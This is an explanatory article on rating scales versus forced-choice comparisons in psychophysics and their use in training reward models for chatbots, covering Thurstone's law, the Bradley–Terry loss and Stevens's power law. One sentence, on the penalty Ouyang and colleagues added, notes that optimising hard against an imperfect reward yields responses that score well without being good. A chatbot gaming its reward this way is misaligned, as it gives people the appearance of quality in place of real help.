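# Magnitude Scaling and Forced Choice as Sources of Human Preference Data for Reward Models

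## Two ways of asking people what they prefer

Researchers can learn what people prefer by asking them to give each item a number or by showing them two items and asking which is better. Researchers in psychophysics, the branch of psychology that measures how strong things seem to people, have used and compared both methods for more than a century. Companies and laboratories that build language models, the programs behind chatbots, now collect both kinds of judgement to train reward models, which score a chatbot's responses. If the two methods give different results for the same items, the choice of method changes what the chatbot learns.

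Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023) report a case in *Peering Through Preferences* where the two methods disagreed. They asked Alpaca-7B, a small language model, to write a fill-in-the-blank question using the word "peeling". The question had to be 15 to 30 words long, contain one blank, and have PersonX as its answer. One response was short and asked which of two people peeling an orange together was better at it. The other was a longer story. Neither contained a blank. Three people rated each response on its own, on a scale from 1 to 7. The short response got 4, 4 and 5, and the story got 2, 1 and 2, mostly because it broke the rules. When three other people compared the responses side by side, two of them picked the story. One explained that it made a riddle of the task, while the short response was "kind of boring in comparison".

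Three judges per question is very few, the people who chose were not the people who rated, and Bansal and colleagues picked the example because it showed a conflict. That conflict could come from who happened to answer. But the explanations suggest that the two groups also judged in different ways. The raters mostly checked a response against the instructions, while the two people who picked the story talked about how it compared with the other response.

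### The judgement tasks

A *rating* is a number or category that a person gives to an item on a scale the researcher supplies. In the example, 1 stood for a useless response and 7 for one that the judge could not think how to improve. In *magnitude estimation*, people choose their own numbers relative to a reference item. If the researcher gives the reference a value of 10, an item that seems twice as strong should get 20. The ratios between these numbers are meant to reflect how the items compare, whereas a response rated 6 is not necessarily twice as good as one rated 3. *Magnitude scaling* is the umbrella term for methods in which people report amounts directly, including both rating and magnitude estimation.

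In a *forced choice*, a person sees two items and must say which has more of some quality, or which is preferable. The strict version allows no tie, so somebody who sees no difference has to guess. Other versions let people decline to choose. Bansal and colleagues offered an "equal" button and asked people to use it sparingly, and Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, let people mark two video clips as equally good or as impossible to compare. Ties complicate any comparison between methods, because two responses that both get a rating of 5 are tied even if the same judge would readily have picked one of them.

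The number of items a person sees is separate from the form of the answer. *Separate evaluation* means judging an item alone, and *joint evaluation* means judging it alongside an alternative. Ratings usually use separate evaluation and choices are always joint, so an experiment that compares ordinary ratings with ordinary choices changes both the form of the answer and the number of items in view. Some designs separate the two. Bansal and colleagues also had people rate both responses while seeing the pair together. Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, asked people how much they would pay to get one response instead of the other, which gives a number for the pair. Graded comparisons, which run from "A is much better" to "B is much better", also yield a number, though Lambert, in *Preference Data*, a chapter of his online book, classes them with rankings because of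 what the number describes.

Researchers use both methods to estimate an item's *scale value*, its position on an unobserved line of quality. The distance between two items on that line is the strength of the preference between them. With ratings, researchers usually take the average as the estimate. With choices, they start from the *win rate*, the share of comparisons in which people pick one item over another, and convert it into a distance with the Thurstone or Bradley–Terry model.

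### From judgements to a reward model

A reward model is a program, usually built from a language model, that takes a prompt and a response and returns a number. The number predicts how good the response would seem to people. Developers need reward models because training a chatbot takes far more judgements than people can supply.

Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) described the best-known method, which produced OpenAI's InstructGPT, in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. About 40 contractors wrote good answers to sample prompts, and OpenAI trained GPT-3 to imitate these answers. The contractors then ranked sets of four to nine of the model's responses to the same prompt. OpenAI split each ranking into pairs (six for four responses, 36 for nine) and trained the reward model on the pairs from about 33,000 prompts.

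The training itself is a loop. The reward model scores both responses in a pair, and a formula turns the difference between the scores *r* into a predicted chance that people prefer A to B:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

Under the Bradley–Terry model, equal scores give a 50% chance that people prefer A. A lead of 1 for A gives 73%, and a lead of 2 gives 88%. If people preferred A, the training algorithm adjusts the model's internal settings to increase A's lead. The adjustment is large if the model had scored B well above A, and close to zero if it had already scored A well above B. After many thousands of pairs, the scores settle into values that predict the choices fairly well. Scores have no natural zero because the formula uses only the difference between them, so Ouyang and colleagues shifted theirs until the contractors' answers averaged zero.

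Ratings can be used to train a reward model more directly, without pairing responses. Bansal and colleagues rescaled their 1-to-7 ratings to run from 0 to 1 and trained a reward model to predict each response's rating by minimizing the squared error.

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) lists several uses for a reward model's score. Developers can use it to filter training data. They can also have the chatbot write many responses to a prompt and keep the one with the highest score, which is called *best-of-n*; Bansal and colleagues used 64 responses. Or they can run reinforcement learning, in which the chatbot writes a response, the reward model scores it, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. Ouyang and colleagues added a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model, because optimising hard against an imperfect score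 tends to produce responses that score well without being good.

Lambert and Timbers (2026), in *Frontier Post-Training Recipe Survey*, describe how recipes have changed since 2022, shifting towards reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks and, by 2026, towards training many specialist models and merging them. A program can often check answers in mathematics or code, which removes the need for a reward model, but open-ended requests have no such check. For those, *RRC* (2026) still relies on reward models, trained on 40,500 labelled human preferences.

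### Winner, ordering and distance

Two methods can agree at three levels. *Winner agreement* means both produce the same winner in a given pair. *Ordering agreement* means they put many items in the same order after averaging over judges. *Distance agreement*, the most demanding level, also requires the gaps between items to match after adjusting for the methods' different units.

The table below uses invented data to show ordering without distance. People judge four answers to a question about how much of a painkiller is safe to take, using both methods. The scale values in the choice column come from the formula above, with D set to zero.

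| Response | Mean rating (1–7) | Rating gap to next | Chosen over next | Scale value from choices | Choice gap to next |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: correct | 6.4 | 0.3 | 90% | 4.8 | 2.2 |
| B: same as A, with an obvious spelling mistake | 6.1 | 3.9 | 90% | 2.6 | 2.2 |
| C: gives a dangerous dose | 2.2 | 0.4 | 60% | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| D: same dangerous dose, clumsier wording | 1.8 | – | – | 0 | – |

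Both methods rank the responses A, B, C, D. In the ratings, the gap between B and C is thirteen times the gap between A and B, but in the choices the two gaps are equal. Nearly everyone picks the correct spelling over the misspelling and the safe dose over the dangerous one, so the win rates don't show that the dangerous dose is the more serious fault. The contrast between a misspelling and bad medical advice comes from Whitfill and Slocum, who use it to argue against the Bradley–Terry model.

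Noise in single judgements limits even winner agreement, which looks like the easiest level to reach. Suppose a single choice between C and D favours C 60% of the time, and a single pair of ratings independently does the same. The two judgements will name the same winner only 52% of the time (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4), even though the methods in this example do not differ. For A and B, with 90% in place of 60%, they will agree 82% of the time. Frequent disagreement between individual judgements is therefore weak evidence of a real difference between methods, unless the study also shows how often repeated judgements by the same method disagree.

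Training can depend on all three levels. A reward model trained on choices is given only the winner of each pair, so every wrong winner pushes its scores in the wrong direction. The usual test of a reward model also depends on winners. It measures *accuracy*, the share of pairs in which the model gives the better response the higher score. Best-of-n needs an ordering, or at least the top response in one. It would select A from the table whichever column supplied the scores, and changing the size of the gaps without changing the order would not affect its choice.

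Reinforcement learning is sensitive to the size of the gaps between scores. If a developer rescales both columns of the table to run from 0 to 1, correcting the spelling mistake earns 0.07 under the ratings and correcting the dose earns 0.85, while each earns 0.46 under the choices. A chatbot in training cannot improve everywhere at once, and the size of these rewards determines which improvements it makes. Whitfill and Slocum tracked 100 test examples during a training run on choices and found that the fit got worse on 27% of them while it improved overall. They also prove that no algorithm given only the winner of each comparison can always find the model that people would most prefer. In their example, one model is slightly better on two of three prompts, while the other corrects a critical medical error on the third. Counting wins selects the first model, although people would prefer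 the second.

Gaps also affect training speed. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studies *reward variance*, which measures how widely a reward model spreads its scores over the responses a chatbot is likely to write. The paper proves that the time needed for a given improvement grows at least in proportion to the inverse cube root of this variance, so a thousandfold drop in variance makes the minimum time ten times longer. A perfectly accurate reward model that gives all the likely responses nearly the same score can train a chatbot more slowly than a much less accurate one. Some of the proofs cover only a simplified kind of chatbot, but experiments on models with up to 8 billion parameters fitted the theory.

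A wider spread of scores is not always better, however. Malik and colleagues test reward models on requests such as "Name a color of the rainbow", where several answers are equally right. A good reward model should score "red" and "green" about the same, and the gap between right and wrong answers should exceed the spread among the right ones. A forced choice without ties would make an annotator pick between "red" and "green".

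### The claim that people compare better than they score

Reward models have mostly been trained on comparisons rather than scores. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) traces the modern approach to two 2011 papers that replaced numerical rewards with preferences between pairs, and Lambert describes training on rankings as common practice. The usual justification is that people are more reliable when they compare than when they score. In an influential statement of this view, Christiano and colleagues wrote that they found it "much easier for humans to provide consistent comparisons than consistent absolute scores". They offered this as experience from their project. Their experiment comparing the two kinds of data used computer-generated feedback, so it shows which kind a program learns from more easily but doesn't measure how consistent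 people are.

The reasons behind the claim are plausible. *A practical guide and software for analysing pairwise comparison experiments* (2017) points out that one person's 5 may be another's 7, and that even a single person's scale can shift from one day to the next. A comparison avoids this problem because the judge needs no scale. *Comparative Separation* (2026) goes further and credits Thurstone's law of comparative judgment with establishing that people are more consistent in comparisons than in ratings. But the law is a model for turning choice proportions into scale values, so it cannot by itself show that ratings are less consistent.

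Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014) tested the claim in *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?* They ran seven tasks on a crowdsourcing site, each with 100 workers, and randomly assigned every worker either to give numbers or to choose between two items. To compare the results, they turned the numbers into choices by checking which was larger. Choices had the lower error in all seven tasks. For distances between cities, the error was 17% with choices and 46% with numbers; for the areas of circles, it was 6% and 18%. Workers also finished the choice version faster in every task, although this may be partly because they had fewer answers to give.

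Five of those tasks had a correct answer, which preferences do not. For the two closest to preference, judging advertising taglines and the relevance of search results, Shah and colleagues could only measure how often workers disagreed with one another. The advantage of choices shrank to 2 percentage points for taglines (29% against 31%) and 5 for relevance (22% against 27%). A choice also carries less information than a number, so its error has to be low enough to make up for the loss. *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026) offers more recent support for choices. Its five experts judged paintings both ways and agreed with one another more closely on all five qualities when they chose.

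Reliability is different from agreement between the methods. In the orange-peeling case, the raters were closer to unanimous than the choosers, yet a different response came out ahead under each method. Psychologists, linguists and AI researchers have tested reliability by having the same people judge the same items again, and agreement by putting the same items through both methods.

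## Theory: what a scale built from choices measures

A choice between two items shows which one a person prefers but not by how much, so researchers who build a scale from choices estimate the distances between items from how inconsistent the choices are. Someone who compares the same two items many times will not always pick the same one, and two people will not always agree. These reversals are common when two items are close in quality and rare when they are far apart, so the rate at which one item beats another can serve as a measure of how much better it is. If everybody always picked the better item, choices would reveal the order of the items but not the size of the gaps between them.

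### Adding up just noticeable differences

The idea goes back to Gustav Fechner, a German physicist whose *Elemente der Psychophysik* (1860) founded psychophysics. Fechner wanted to measure how heavy an object feels, rather than its weight in grams. *Estimation of perceptual scales using ordinal embedding* (Haghiri, Wichmann and von Luxburg, 2019) gives the usual account of his method, in which the unit is the *just noticeable difference*, the smallest change a person can detect. Fechner treated every such difference as an equal step in sensation, so the felt distance between two weights is the number of steps between them.

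Ernst Weber had already found that the just noticeable increase is a roughly constant fraction of the starting weight. Suppose the fraction is 10%. Starting from 100 grams, the steps fall at 110 and 121 grams, and starting from 1,000 grams they fall at 1,100 and 1,210. Both journeys take two steps, so they should feel like equal increases. Equal ratios of weight produce equal differences in sensation, which means that sensation S grows with the logarithm of the physical magnitude R, where K is a constant:

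S = K log R

Dzhafarov and Colonius (2011), in *The Fechnerian Idea*, dispute this history because Fechner's book contains two derivations of the logarithmic law that do not use just noticeable differences. Fechner started from the principle that the felt difference between two magnitudes depends only on their ratio. If felt differences also add up, so that the distance from A to C is the distance from A to B plus the distance from B to C, then a logarithm is the only regular function that fits. The psychologist Algom agrees that Fechner's law does not require Weber's. For Dzhafarov and Colonius, Fechner's lasting idea was to measure, at each point along the physical scale, how fast the chance of a "heavier" judgement rises as the weight increases, and to sum these rates between two weights. On either reading, large distances are calculated from how well people tell apart magnitudes that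 are close together.

Fechner's method counts steps along a physical quantity, and handwriting, drawings and chatbot responses have no such quantity. The step, called the just noticeable difference, also has no sharp threshold, because people detect a difference more and more often as it grows. In *A Mental Unit of Measurement*, Thurstone wrote that nobody had ever found a just noticeable difference, and that researchers had to pick a detection rate, usually 75%, to give the term meaning.

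### The law of comparative judgment

Louis Thurstone taught psychophysics at the University of Chicago in the 1920s and found experiments with lifted weights dull. As he recalled in *The Measurement of Value*, he asked students which of two offences was more serious, or which of two nationalities they would rather associate with, and tabulated the share who chose each. He then looked for a theory that could recover a number erased from the table using the remaining entries.

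Thurstone's solution, set out in *Psychophysical Analysis*, starts from the fact that the same item can make a different impression each time. Impressions of item A scatter around an average, S_A, which is its scale value. Their standard deviation, σ_A, is the *judgement noise*, which Thurstone called the "discriminal dispersion". Item B has its own average and noise. In a comparison, the person receives one impression of each item and picks the item with the higher one, so A wins whenever A's impression minus B's is above zero.

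If both sets of impressions follow a normal curve, the difference between them normally does too. It has an average of S_A − S_B. Its standard deviation combines the two noises and depends on ρ, the correlation between them, which is positive if both impressions tend to be high or low together. A's win rate is the share of this curve that lies above zero:

P(A over B) = Φ((S_A − S_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B² − 2ρσ_Aσ_B))

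Here Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal curve below x. Researchers know the win rate and want the distance, so they run the formula backwards. They look up x_AB, the value at which Φ equals the observed win rate (0 for 50%, 0.674 for 75%, 2.33 for 99%), and multiply:

S_A − S_B = x_AB √(σ_A² + σ_B² − 2ρσ_Aσ_B)

This is the law of comparative judgment, which Thurstone published in *A Law of Comparative Judgment* in 1927. In its general form it has too many unknowns to solve, because every pair could have its own correlation. Thurstone therefore described five cases with progressively stronger assumptions. If all correlations are zero, the remaining unknowns are each item's scale value and noise level. Setting one item's value to 0 and its noise to 1 leaves 2n − 2 unknowns for n items, and each of the n(n − 1)/2 pairs supplies one equation. Four items give six equations for six unknowns,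 and larger sets give extra equations for checking the answer.

*Case V*, the simplest, also makes the noise the same for every item. With that noise as the unit of measurement, the law becomes:

S_A − S_B = √2 × x_AB

A 75% win rate then means a distance of 0.95. Thurstone recommended Case V only for "rather coarse scaling", but the software in *A practical guide and software for analysing pairwise comparison experiments* uses it, with the unit rescaled so that a 75% win rate is a distance of exactly 1.

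The normal curve is part of the scale's definition. Nobody can observe impressions directly, so Thurstone spaced the items along the line in whatever way made the impressions normal. This would be circular if researchers couldn't check the distances for consistency. The distance between A and B should be the same whether they calculate it from comparisons with C, D or E.

### The Bradley–Terry model and its loss

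Reward models usually rest on the Bradley–Terry model, which reaches nearly the same place from a simpler starting point. Give every response a positive worth, w, and let its chance of winning be its share of the total worth in the pair:

P(A over B) = w_A / (w_A + w_B)

A response with a worth of 3 beats a response with a worth of 1 in 75% of comparisons. Psychologists call this the Luce choice rule (Dumoulin, Johnson and colleagues, 2023, *A density estimation perspective on learning from pairwise human preferences*). If each worth is written as e^r, where r is the reward model's score, dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by e^(r_A) gives the reward-model formula from the previous section, or σ(r_A − r_B) for short. Here σ followed by a bracket means the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that closely resembles Φ. The Bradley–Terry model is therefore Case V with logistic instead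 of normal noise in the difference.

To fit the scores, developers look for those that make the recorded choices most probable. If a person picked A, the model gave that choice a probability of σ(r_A − r_B). Multiplying such probabilities over all the records gives the likelihood of the whole dataset. A product of thousands of fractions is too small to handle comfortably, so developers take its logarithm, which turns the product into a sum, and reverse the sign so that lower is better. Each choice of A over B then contributes a loss of

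−log σ(r_A − r_B)

When A is chosen, the loss is 0.69 if the scores are equal, 0.13 if A's score is 2 higher and 2.13 if it is 2 lower. The slope of the loss, which sets the size of each correction to the scores, equals in magnitude the probability the model gave to the outcome that did not happen.

Suppose people choose A over B in a share p of many comparisons. The training loss is lowest when σ(r_A − r_B) = p, so the best gap between the scores is log(p / (1 − p)), the logarithm of the odds. Dumoulin and colleagues prove more generally that if annotators follow the Luce rule and every pair can appear in the data, the best possible score for a response is the logarithm of its worth to the annotators, plus a constant. In their simulation, a small neural network trained on 32,768 choices recovered the known preferences that generated them.

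### One example in both models

Suppose A beats B 75% of the time and B beats C 75% of the time, and nobody has compared A with C. In Case V, each win rate corresponds to an x of 0.674. Distances add, so the x for A and C is 1.349, and A should beat C Φ(1.349) = 91% of the time. In the Bradley–Terry model, 75% means odds of 3 to 1. Odds multiply, so the odds that A beats C are 9 to 1, or 90%.

The models' predictions differ more over longer chains. The table shows the predicted win rate of the top item over the bottom one when each item beats the next 75% of the time.

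| Number of 75% steps | Thurstone, Case V | Bradley–Terry |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75.0% | 75.0% |
| 2 | 91.1% | 90.0% |
| 3 | 97.8% | 96.4% |
| 4 | 99.7% | 98.8% |

For two items four steps apart, the normal curve predicts that the lower one will win about once in 290 comparisons, and the logistic curve predicts once in 82. Telling which curve is right would take hundreds of comparisons of a single pair, and hardly anyone collects that many. The decision between the two models matters much less than the assumptions they share, and *A practical guide and software for analysing pairwise comparison experiments* treats it as a matter of taste.

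### The unit is noise

Distances on either scale are multiples of judgement noise, so they change when the noise changes, even if the items seem the same. Thurstone gave the example of practice in the laboratory. A practised observer sees two lights about as bright as a beginner does but tells them apart more reliably. If the lights are one unit apart and the beginner's noise is 1 for each, the beginner picks the brighter one 76% of the time. A practised observer with half the noise picks it 92% of the time. Fitting Case V separately to each observer's choices gives a distance twice as large for the practised observer.

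If noise shrinks evenly, every distance grows by the same factor and the ratios between distances stay the same. Two groups of annotators with the same tastes can therefore produce reward scores with different spreads because one group works more carefully. A developer who mixes their data gets a scale whose unit is somewhere between the two groups' units.

The noise also includes disagreement between people. Thurstone wrote in *An Experimental Study of Nationality Preferences* that the law ideally applies to one observer who judges each pair several hundred times. In practice, researchers ask many people once each, so a 75% win rate for A can arise in two ways. Everyone may lean towards A but waver, or three quarters of the people may always prefer A while the rest always prefer B. Case V assigns both the same distance. Thurstone thought it safe to pool single judgements of handwriting from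 many people as long as prejudice did not split the judges. He later doubted this for matters of taste, such as artichokes or oysters, where he thought a group's preferences might be lopsided or fall into two clusters. He proposed having each person repeat the judgements, so that the noise in the formula would be one person's inconsistency and the spread of opinion would be measured separately.

That spread is also a problem for reward models. Dumoulin and colleagues show that a chatbot can end up badly tuned when annotators' choices do not follow the reward model's formula, and they expect trouble when annotators hold diverse views.

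### When nearly everyone agrees

The curve that turns win rates into distances is steep at the ends. In 100 comparisons, going from 55 wins to 56 adds 0.04 to an item's Case V lead, while going from 98 to 99 adds 0.39, about eleven times as much. Thurstone therefore advised giving less weight to pairs with extreme win rates.

At a 100% win rate, the distance becomes infinite. In an example from *A practical guide and software for analysing pairwise comparison experiments*, people compare each pair of three items 30 times. The second item beats the first 27 times, the third beats the second 23 times, and the third beats the first all 30 times. On the guide's scale, where a 75% win rate is one unit, the two smaller gaps are about 1.9 and 1.1, which add up to 3.0. An item ahead by 3.0 wins 98% of the time, so it would win all 30 comparisons about half the time. The 30 wins are therefore consistent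 with a distance of 3, but also with a distance of 10.

Dropping unanimous pairs makes the distances too small, because it discards the evidence for the largest gaps. If those pairs are kept, the most likely scores are too far apart, because a unanimous result sets no upper limit on the gap. The guide shows both errors in 1,000 simulated experiments with known scores. It reduces the bias by adding a *prior*, a mild preference for gaps similar in size to those in the rest of the data. It also advises researchers to compare items of similar quality and to leave out pairs with an obvious winner.

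The Bradley–Terry loss has the same weakness. If A wins every comparison, the loss is 0.13 at a lead of 2, 0.02 at a lead of 4 and 0.0003 at a lead of 8, so a wider lead always fits slightly better. The final lead depends on how long training runs, any penalty for extreme scores and what the model has learned from similar pairs. The more obviously one answer is much worse, as with the dangerous painkiller dose, the less we can learn from the choices about how much worse it is.

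### One choice per pair

Reward-model datasets often contain only one choice for each pair of responses. The win rate within a pair is then 0% or 100%, which shows which response was preferred but not how strongly. The distances between the final scores come from pooling choices across pairs.

In a hypothetical set of 1,000 pairs, each from a different prompt, the responses differ only by one spelling mistake, and people pick the correct version in 900 pairs. A reward model that treats the mistake the same way everywhere minimizes its loss by giving every pair a reward gap of log 9, or about 2.2. The 90% win rate is measured across the whole set, and it applies to each pair only if the pairs are alike. If everyone preferred the correct version in 800 pairs and people picked at random in the other 200, the expected total would still be 900, but a gap of 2.2 would be too small for the 800 pairs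 and too large for the 200.

Thurstone's test also pools evidence, since it erases one pair's win rate and predicts it from the other pairs. He had a win rate for every pair, so he could compare the prediction with the erased number. A developer with only one choice per pair can check how often the reward model correctly predicts the winner in new pairs, but can check its predicted percentages only by grouping pairs that the model treats as similar. Whitfill and Slocum's impossibility result applies to data with one choice per pair.

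Comparisons between responses to the same prompt also don't determine whether a good answer to one question should score higher than a good answer to another. The scores have no natural zero, so adding 5 to the score of every response to one prompt changes none of the predictions. Any relation between scores for different prompts comes from how the reward model generalises.

### What breaks the scale

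#### Unequal noise

Some items are harder to judge than others, and Case V wrongly places these items closer together on the scale. In *Equally Often Noticed Differences*, Thurstone worked through an example with three handwriting specimens. A is easy to judge, B has 1.5 times A's noise, and C has 1.5 times B's. If A's noise is 1, B lies 1 unit above A, and C lies 1.5 units above B, then B beats A 71% of the time and C beats B 71% of the time. Case V therefore makes the two gaps equal, although the second is 1.5 times as large as the first.

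When two items are compared directly, the better one wins more than half the time, even if their noise is unequal. But unequal noise can reverse the order of two items that are never compared directly. Let A be 1 unit better than B, with a noise of 0.5 for each, and let C be 1.2 units better than B but hard to judge, with a noise of 2. A beats B 92% of the time and C beats B only 72% of the time, so Case V ranks A above C, although C is better. In the same way, a long, unusual answer could be scored too low relative to a plain one that everybody judges alike.

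With a full table of win rates, researchers can test whether the items have equal noise. Using Thurstone's method, they convert the win rates to x values and plot those from comparisons with one reference item against those from comparisons with another. If the noise is equal, the points fall on a straight line with a slope of 1. In *Stimulus Dispersions in the Method of Constant Stimuli*, Thurstone also set out a way to estimate each item's noise and a criterion for when Case V is adequate. These tests need many judgements per pair.

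#### Correlated impressions

A person in a generous mood may see more merit than usual in both items. The two impressions are then positively correlated, and the shared part cancels out of the difference, which makes the choice more consistent. If the items are one unit apart and the noise in each impression has a standard deviation of 1, the better item wins 76% of the time at a correlation of zero and 84% at a correlation of 0.5. Contrast has the opposite effect, because seeing one item as unusually good makes the other look worse. The correlation is then negative, and at −0.5 the better item wins 72% of the time. Thurstone argued that contrast is slight for complicated things such as handwriting, and that researchers could assume a correlation of zero when the items were close together.

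Case V's assumption that the two impressions are uncorrelated is doubtful when the responses share most of their text, because a reader's reaction to the shared part affects both impressions equally. If the correlation is 0.98, a lead of only 0.26 is enough for a 90% win rate. Under Case V, the same win rate implies a lead of 1.81, about seven times as large. This would explain how a spelling mistake and a dangerous dose can both produce a 90% win rate. The misspelled answer is otherwise identical to its rival, so the small difference is easy to notice.

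#### Intransitive choices and several qualities

A scale puts items on one line, so if A is ahead of B and B is ahead of C, A has to be ahead of C. Choices can break this rule. For example, three equal groups of annotators might care most about accuracy, brevity and friendliness, and rank three responses A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B respectively. Two thirds of the annotators then prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. The best-fitting Bradley–Terry model gives all three responses the same score and predicts 50% for every pair. It would do the same if the annotators were indifferent, even though each of them has a firm preference.

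A single person's choices can also form a cycle. *A practical guide and software for analysing pairwise comparison experiments* attributes natural cycles to items with several aspects, when a different aspect determines the choice in each comparison. Researchers can place such items in a space of two or more dimensions, but the result is harder to interpret, and a developer who needs a single reward still has to decide how to weigh the dimensions.

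Judging on several qualities can also distort the distances on the scale without producing a cycle. If A and B differ in accuracy but B and C differ in tone, 75% win rates for A over B and B over C don't guarantee a 90% win rate for A over C. Thurstone avoided some of this by naming the quality in advance, because handwriting specimens rank differently for general excellence than for letter size. In *The Measurement of Psychological Value*, Thurstone (1929) compared describing a person with one measurement to describing a table by counting its legs. An annotator asked which response is better overall decides how to weigh the qualities, and may weigh them differently for the next pair.

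### Telling apart and feeling

The psychologist S. S. Stevens thought this whole approach was misguided. He objected in *Toward a Resolution of the Fechner-Thurstone Legacy* (1961) that the just noticeable difference measures how much judgements vary, so a scale in these units makes leftover noise "the yardstick of sensory magnitude". In his view, Case V was Fechner's assumption that all just noticeable differences feel equal. Two items can be easy to tell apart and still feel nearly the same in amount, as with the misspelled answer.

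Thurstone had an answer decades earlier. He argued that an impression is not a quantity. It has no parts and is not two or three times as strong or as beautiful as another, so in his view there is no inner amount for the scale to get wrong. Researchers can measure how often an item produces each impression, using the spread for a chosen standard item as the unit, and the scale is sound if its distances are consistent with one another. He also didn't believe that equally noticeable differences always seem equal. He meant the handwriting example to refute that idea, and his general law allows the amount of noise to differ from item to item.

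The answer resolves the complaint about Case V only if researchers estimate the noise separately, which the usual reward-model loss does not do. It is less convincing on felt amounts. People readily judge a dangerous dose to be a much worse fault than a misspelling, and they could do so even if they never made a mistake in picking the better answer. Thurstone came close to this point in *Three Psychophysical Laws*, where he observed that Fechner's law could hold even if nobody ever confused two stimuli. His own law could not measure the distances between stimuli in that case, because every win rate would be 0% or 100%.

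One way around the difficulty is *difference scaling*, which Haghiri and colleagues review. People see two pairs of items and choose the pair that differs more. The differences can be large and obvious, because people compare their sizes rather than try to detect them. The method puts items on a single line, and its usual form also requires their order to be known in advance. Stevens asked people directly for numbers and used them to derive a power law relating sensation to physical intensity, as RIT's *Stevens' Power Law* describes.

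## Theory: what a scale built from numbers measures

Stevens developed magnitude estimation in the 1950s to replace Fechner's sums of just noticeable differences with a direct question about how strong a sensation feels. In a common version that Hanover College describes for students, the experimenter assigns a number to a standard stimulus and people judge the others against it. In another version, which has no standard, people give the first stimulus any number they like and number the later ones in proportion. Stevens averaged the numbers from several observers and fitted a curve to the averages.

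### The power law

The curve was usually a power function. If I is the physical intensity and ψ is the average number people report, then

ψ = k I^a

Here k depends on the units and the exponent a depends on the sense. *A unified framework for perceived magnitude and discriminability of sensory stimuli* (Zhou, Duong and Simoncelli, 2024) gives exponents of 0.33 for the brightness of a small target and 3.5 for an electric shock to the fingertips. The exponent for the length of a line is close to 1. Doubling the light therefore raises its reported brightness by about 26%, doubling a line roughly doubles its reported length, and doubling the current makes the reported shock about 11 times as strong.

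Stevens summed up his power law as "equal stimulus ratios produce equal sensation ratios", whereas in Fechner's law they produce equal differences in sensation. If three lights are each ten times as intense as the one before, a power law with an exponent of 0.33 gives reported brightnesses of 1, 2.1 and 4.6, with growing gaps, while a logarithmic law gives 1, 2 and 3. Stevens took his results as a refutation of Fechner.

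The exponents are not always easy to reproduce. Gottesman (1981), in *A power law for perceived contrast in human vision*, describes conflicting results from magnitude studies of how strong the contrast in a pattern looks. One team's exponents ranged from 0.58 to 1.71 depending on how fine the pattern was, so perceived contrast levelled off for some patterns and accelerated for others. Three other teams found a straight-line relationship for all but the faintest contrasts.

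### How people use numbers

Magnitude estimation assumes that people choose numbers in proportion to the strength of their impressions, so that an impression twice as strong gets a number twice as large. The psychologist Roger Shepard objected in 1981 that nobody knows whether they do. As Haghiri and colleagues explain the objection, people may convert impressions into numbers through an unknown *response transformation*, which magnitude estimation ignores.

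Aguilar, Maertens and Vincent (2026) show in *Using simulation to disambiguate transducer and noise* that people with different impressions can report the same numbers if they also turn impressions into numbers differently. Suppose reported brightness grows as I^0.33, where I is light intensity. If people report numbers in proportion to their impression, the impression also grows as I^0.33. If they report its square root, the impression grows as I^0.66.

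People could give Stevens's data even if Fechner's law were true. Suppose the impression x is K log I, as Fechner thought, and people turn it into a number by raising e to the power cx, where c is a constant. The reported number is then I^(cK), which is a power law. So a good fit to a power function can't show that Fechner was wrong about sensation.

Stevens also used a method without numbers, *cross-modality matching*, in which people might adjust a sound until it seems as strong as a light. Matching gives a power law whether the impressions follow Stevens's power law or Fechner's logarithmic law. If both impressions are logarithmic, with constants K₁ for the light and K₂ for the sound, they match when K₁ log I₁ = K₂ log I₂. The matching sound intensity is then a power function of the light intensity, with exponent K₁/K₂.

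Two tests that Louis Narens proposed in 1996 provide some evidence on the response transformation. In one, a listener makes a sound that seems twice as loud as a starting tone, then another that seems three times as loud as that. If "two" and "three" have their ordinary meanings, the result should match the sound the listener makes when asked for six times as loud. Ellermeier and Faulhammer (2000) and Zimmer (2005) found that it does not. The other test requires only that "twice, then three times" end at the same sound as "three times, then twice", and it usually does. Listeners apply each number consistently, but "twice as loud" doesn't reliably mean a doubling.

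### Ratings on a closed scale

A person doing magnitude estimation can always give a larger number, but someone rating on a scale from 1 to 7 can't go above 7 and has to fit every item into the same seven categories. Psychologists call ratings of this second kind *category ratings*. They usually ask raters to use equal steps rather than equal ratios, so the difference between 2 and 3 should feel the same as the difference between 5 and 6.

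When people judge the same stimuli by category rating and by magnitude estimation, the ratings usually don't rise in a straight line with the estimates. Hagerty and Birnbaum (1978) cite earlier findings that category ratings flatten out as magnitude estimates rise, often along an approximately logarithmic curve. For example, items with magnitude estimates of 10, 20, 40 and 80 might get ratings of roughly 2, 3, 4 and 5. The gap between the top two items is four times the gap between the bottom two in magnitude estimates, but the gaps are about equal in category ratings.

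Stevens blamed the category ratings, arguing that people can't compute differences between sensations and that ratings are biased. Warren Torgerson suggested instead that people perceive a single relation between two stimuli and report it as a ratio or a difference depending on the instructions. Someone who perceives only one relation should rank the pairs 1 and 2 and 10 and 12 in the same order under both instructions, whereas someone who can compute both ratios and differences should reverse the order, because 1 and 2 have the larger ratio but 10 and 12 have the larger difference. Birnbaum (1980) applied three tests to nine experiments, and the results strongly favoured Torgerson's account.

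If Torgerson was right, the single operation is probably closer to a difference. *Problems with So-Called "Direct" Scaling* (1982) reports that when people judge "ratios", their numbers grow roughly exponentially with the subjective difference, while category ratings grow roughly linearly with it. It concludes that magnitude estimates show only the order of items, not how far apart they are. It adds that the exact curves depend on the experiment's stimuli and response numbers, so a rating of 6 can partly reflect the other items in the set.

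An annotator who calls one response "twice as helpful" as another may therefore just be reporting a moderately large difference. This would also explain the logarithmic curve between the two kinds of number, because the logarithm of an exponential function is a straight line.

### Why the choice scale should be a logarithm

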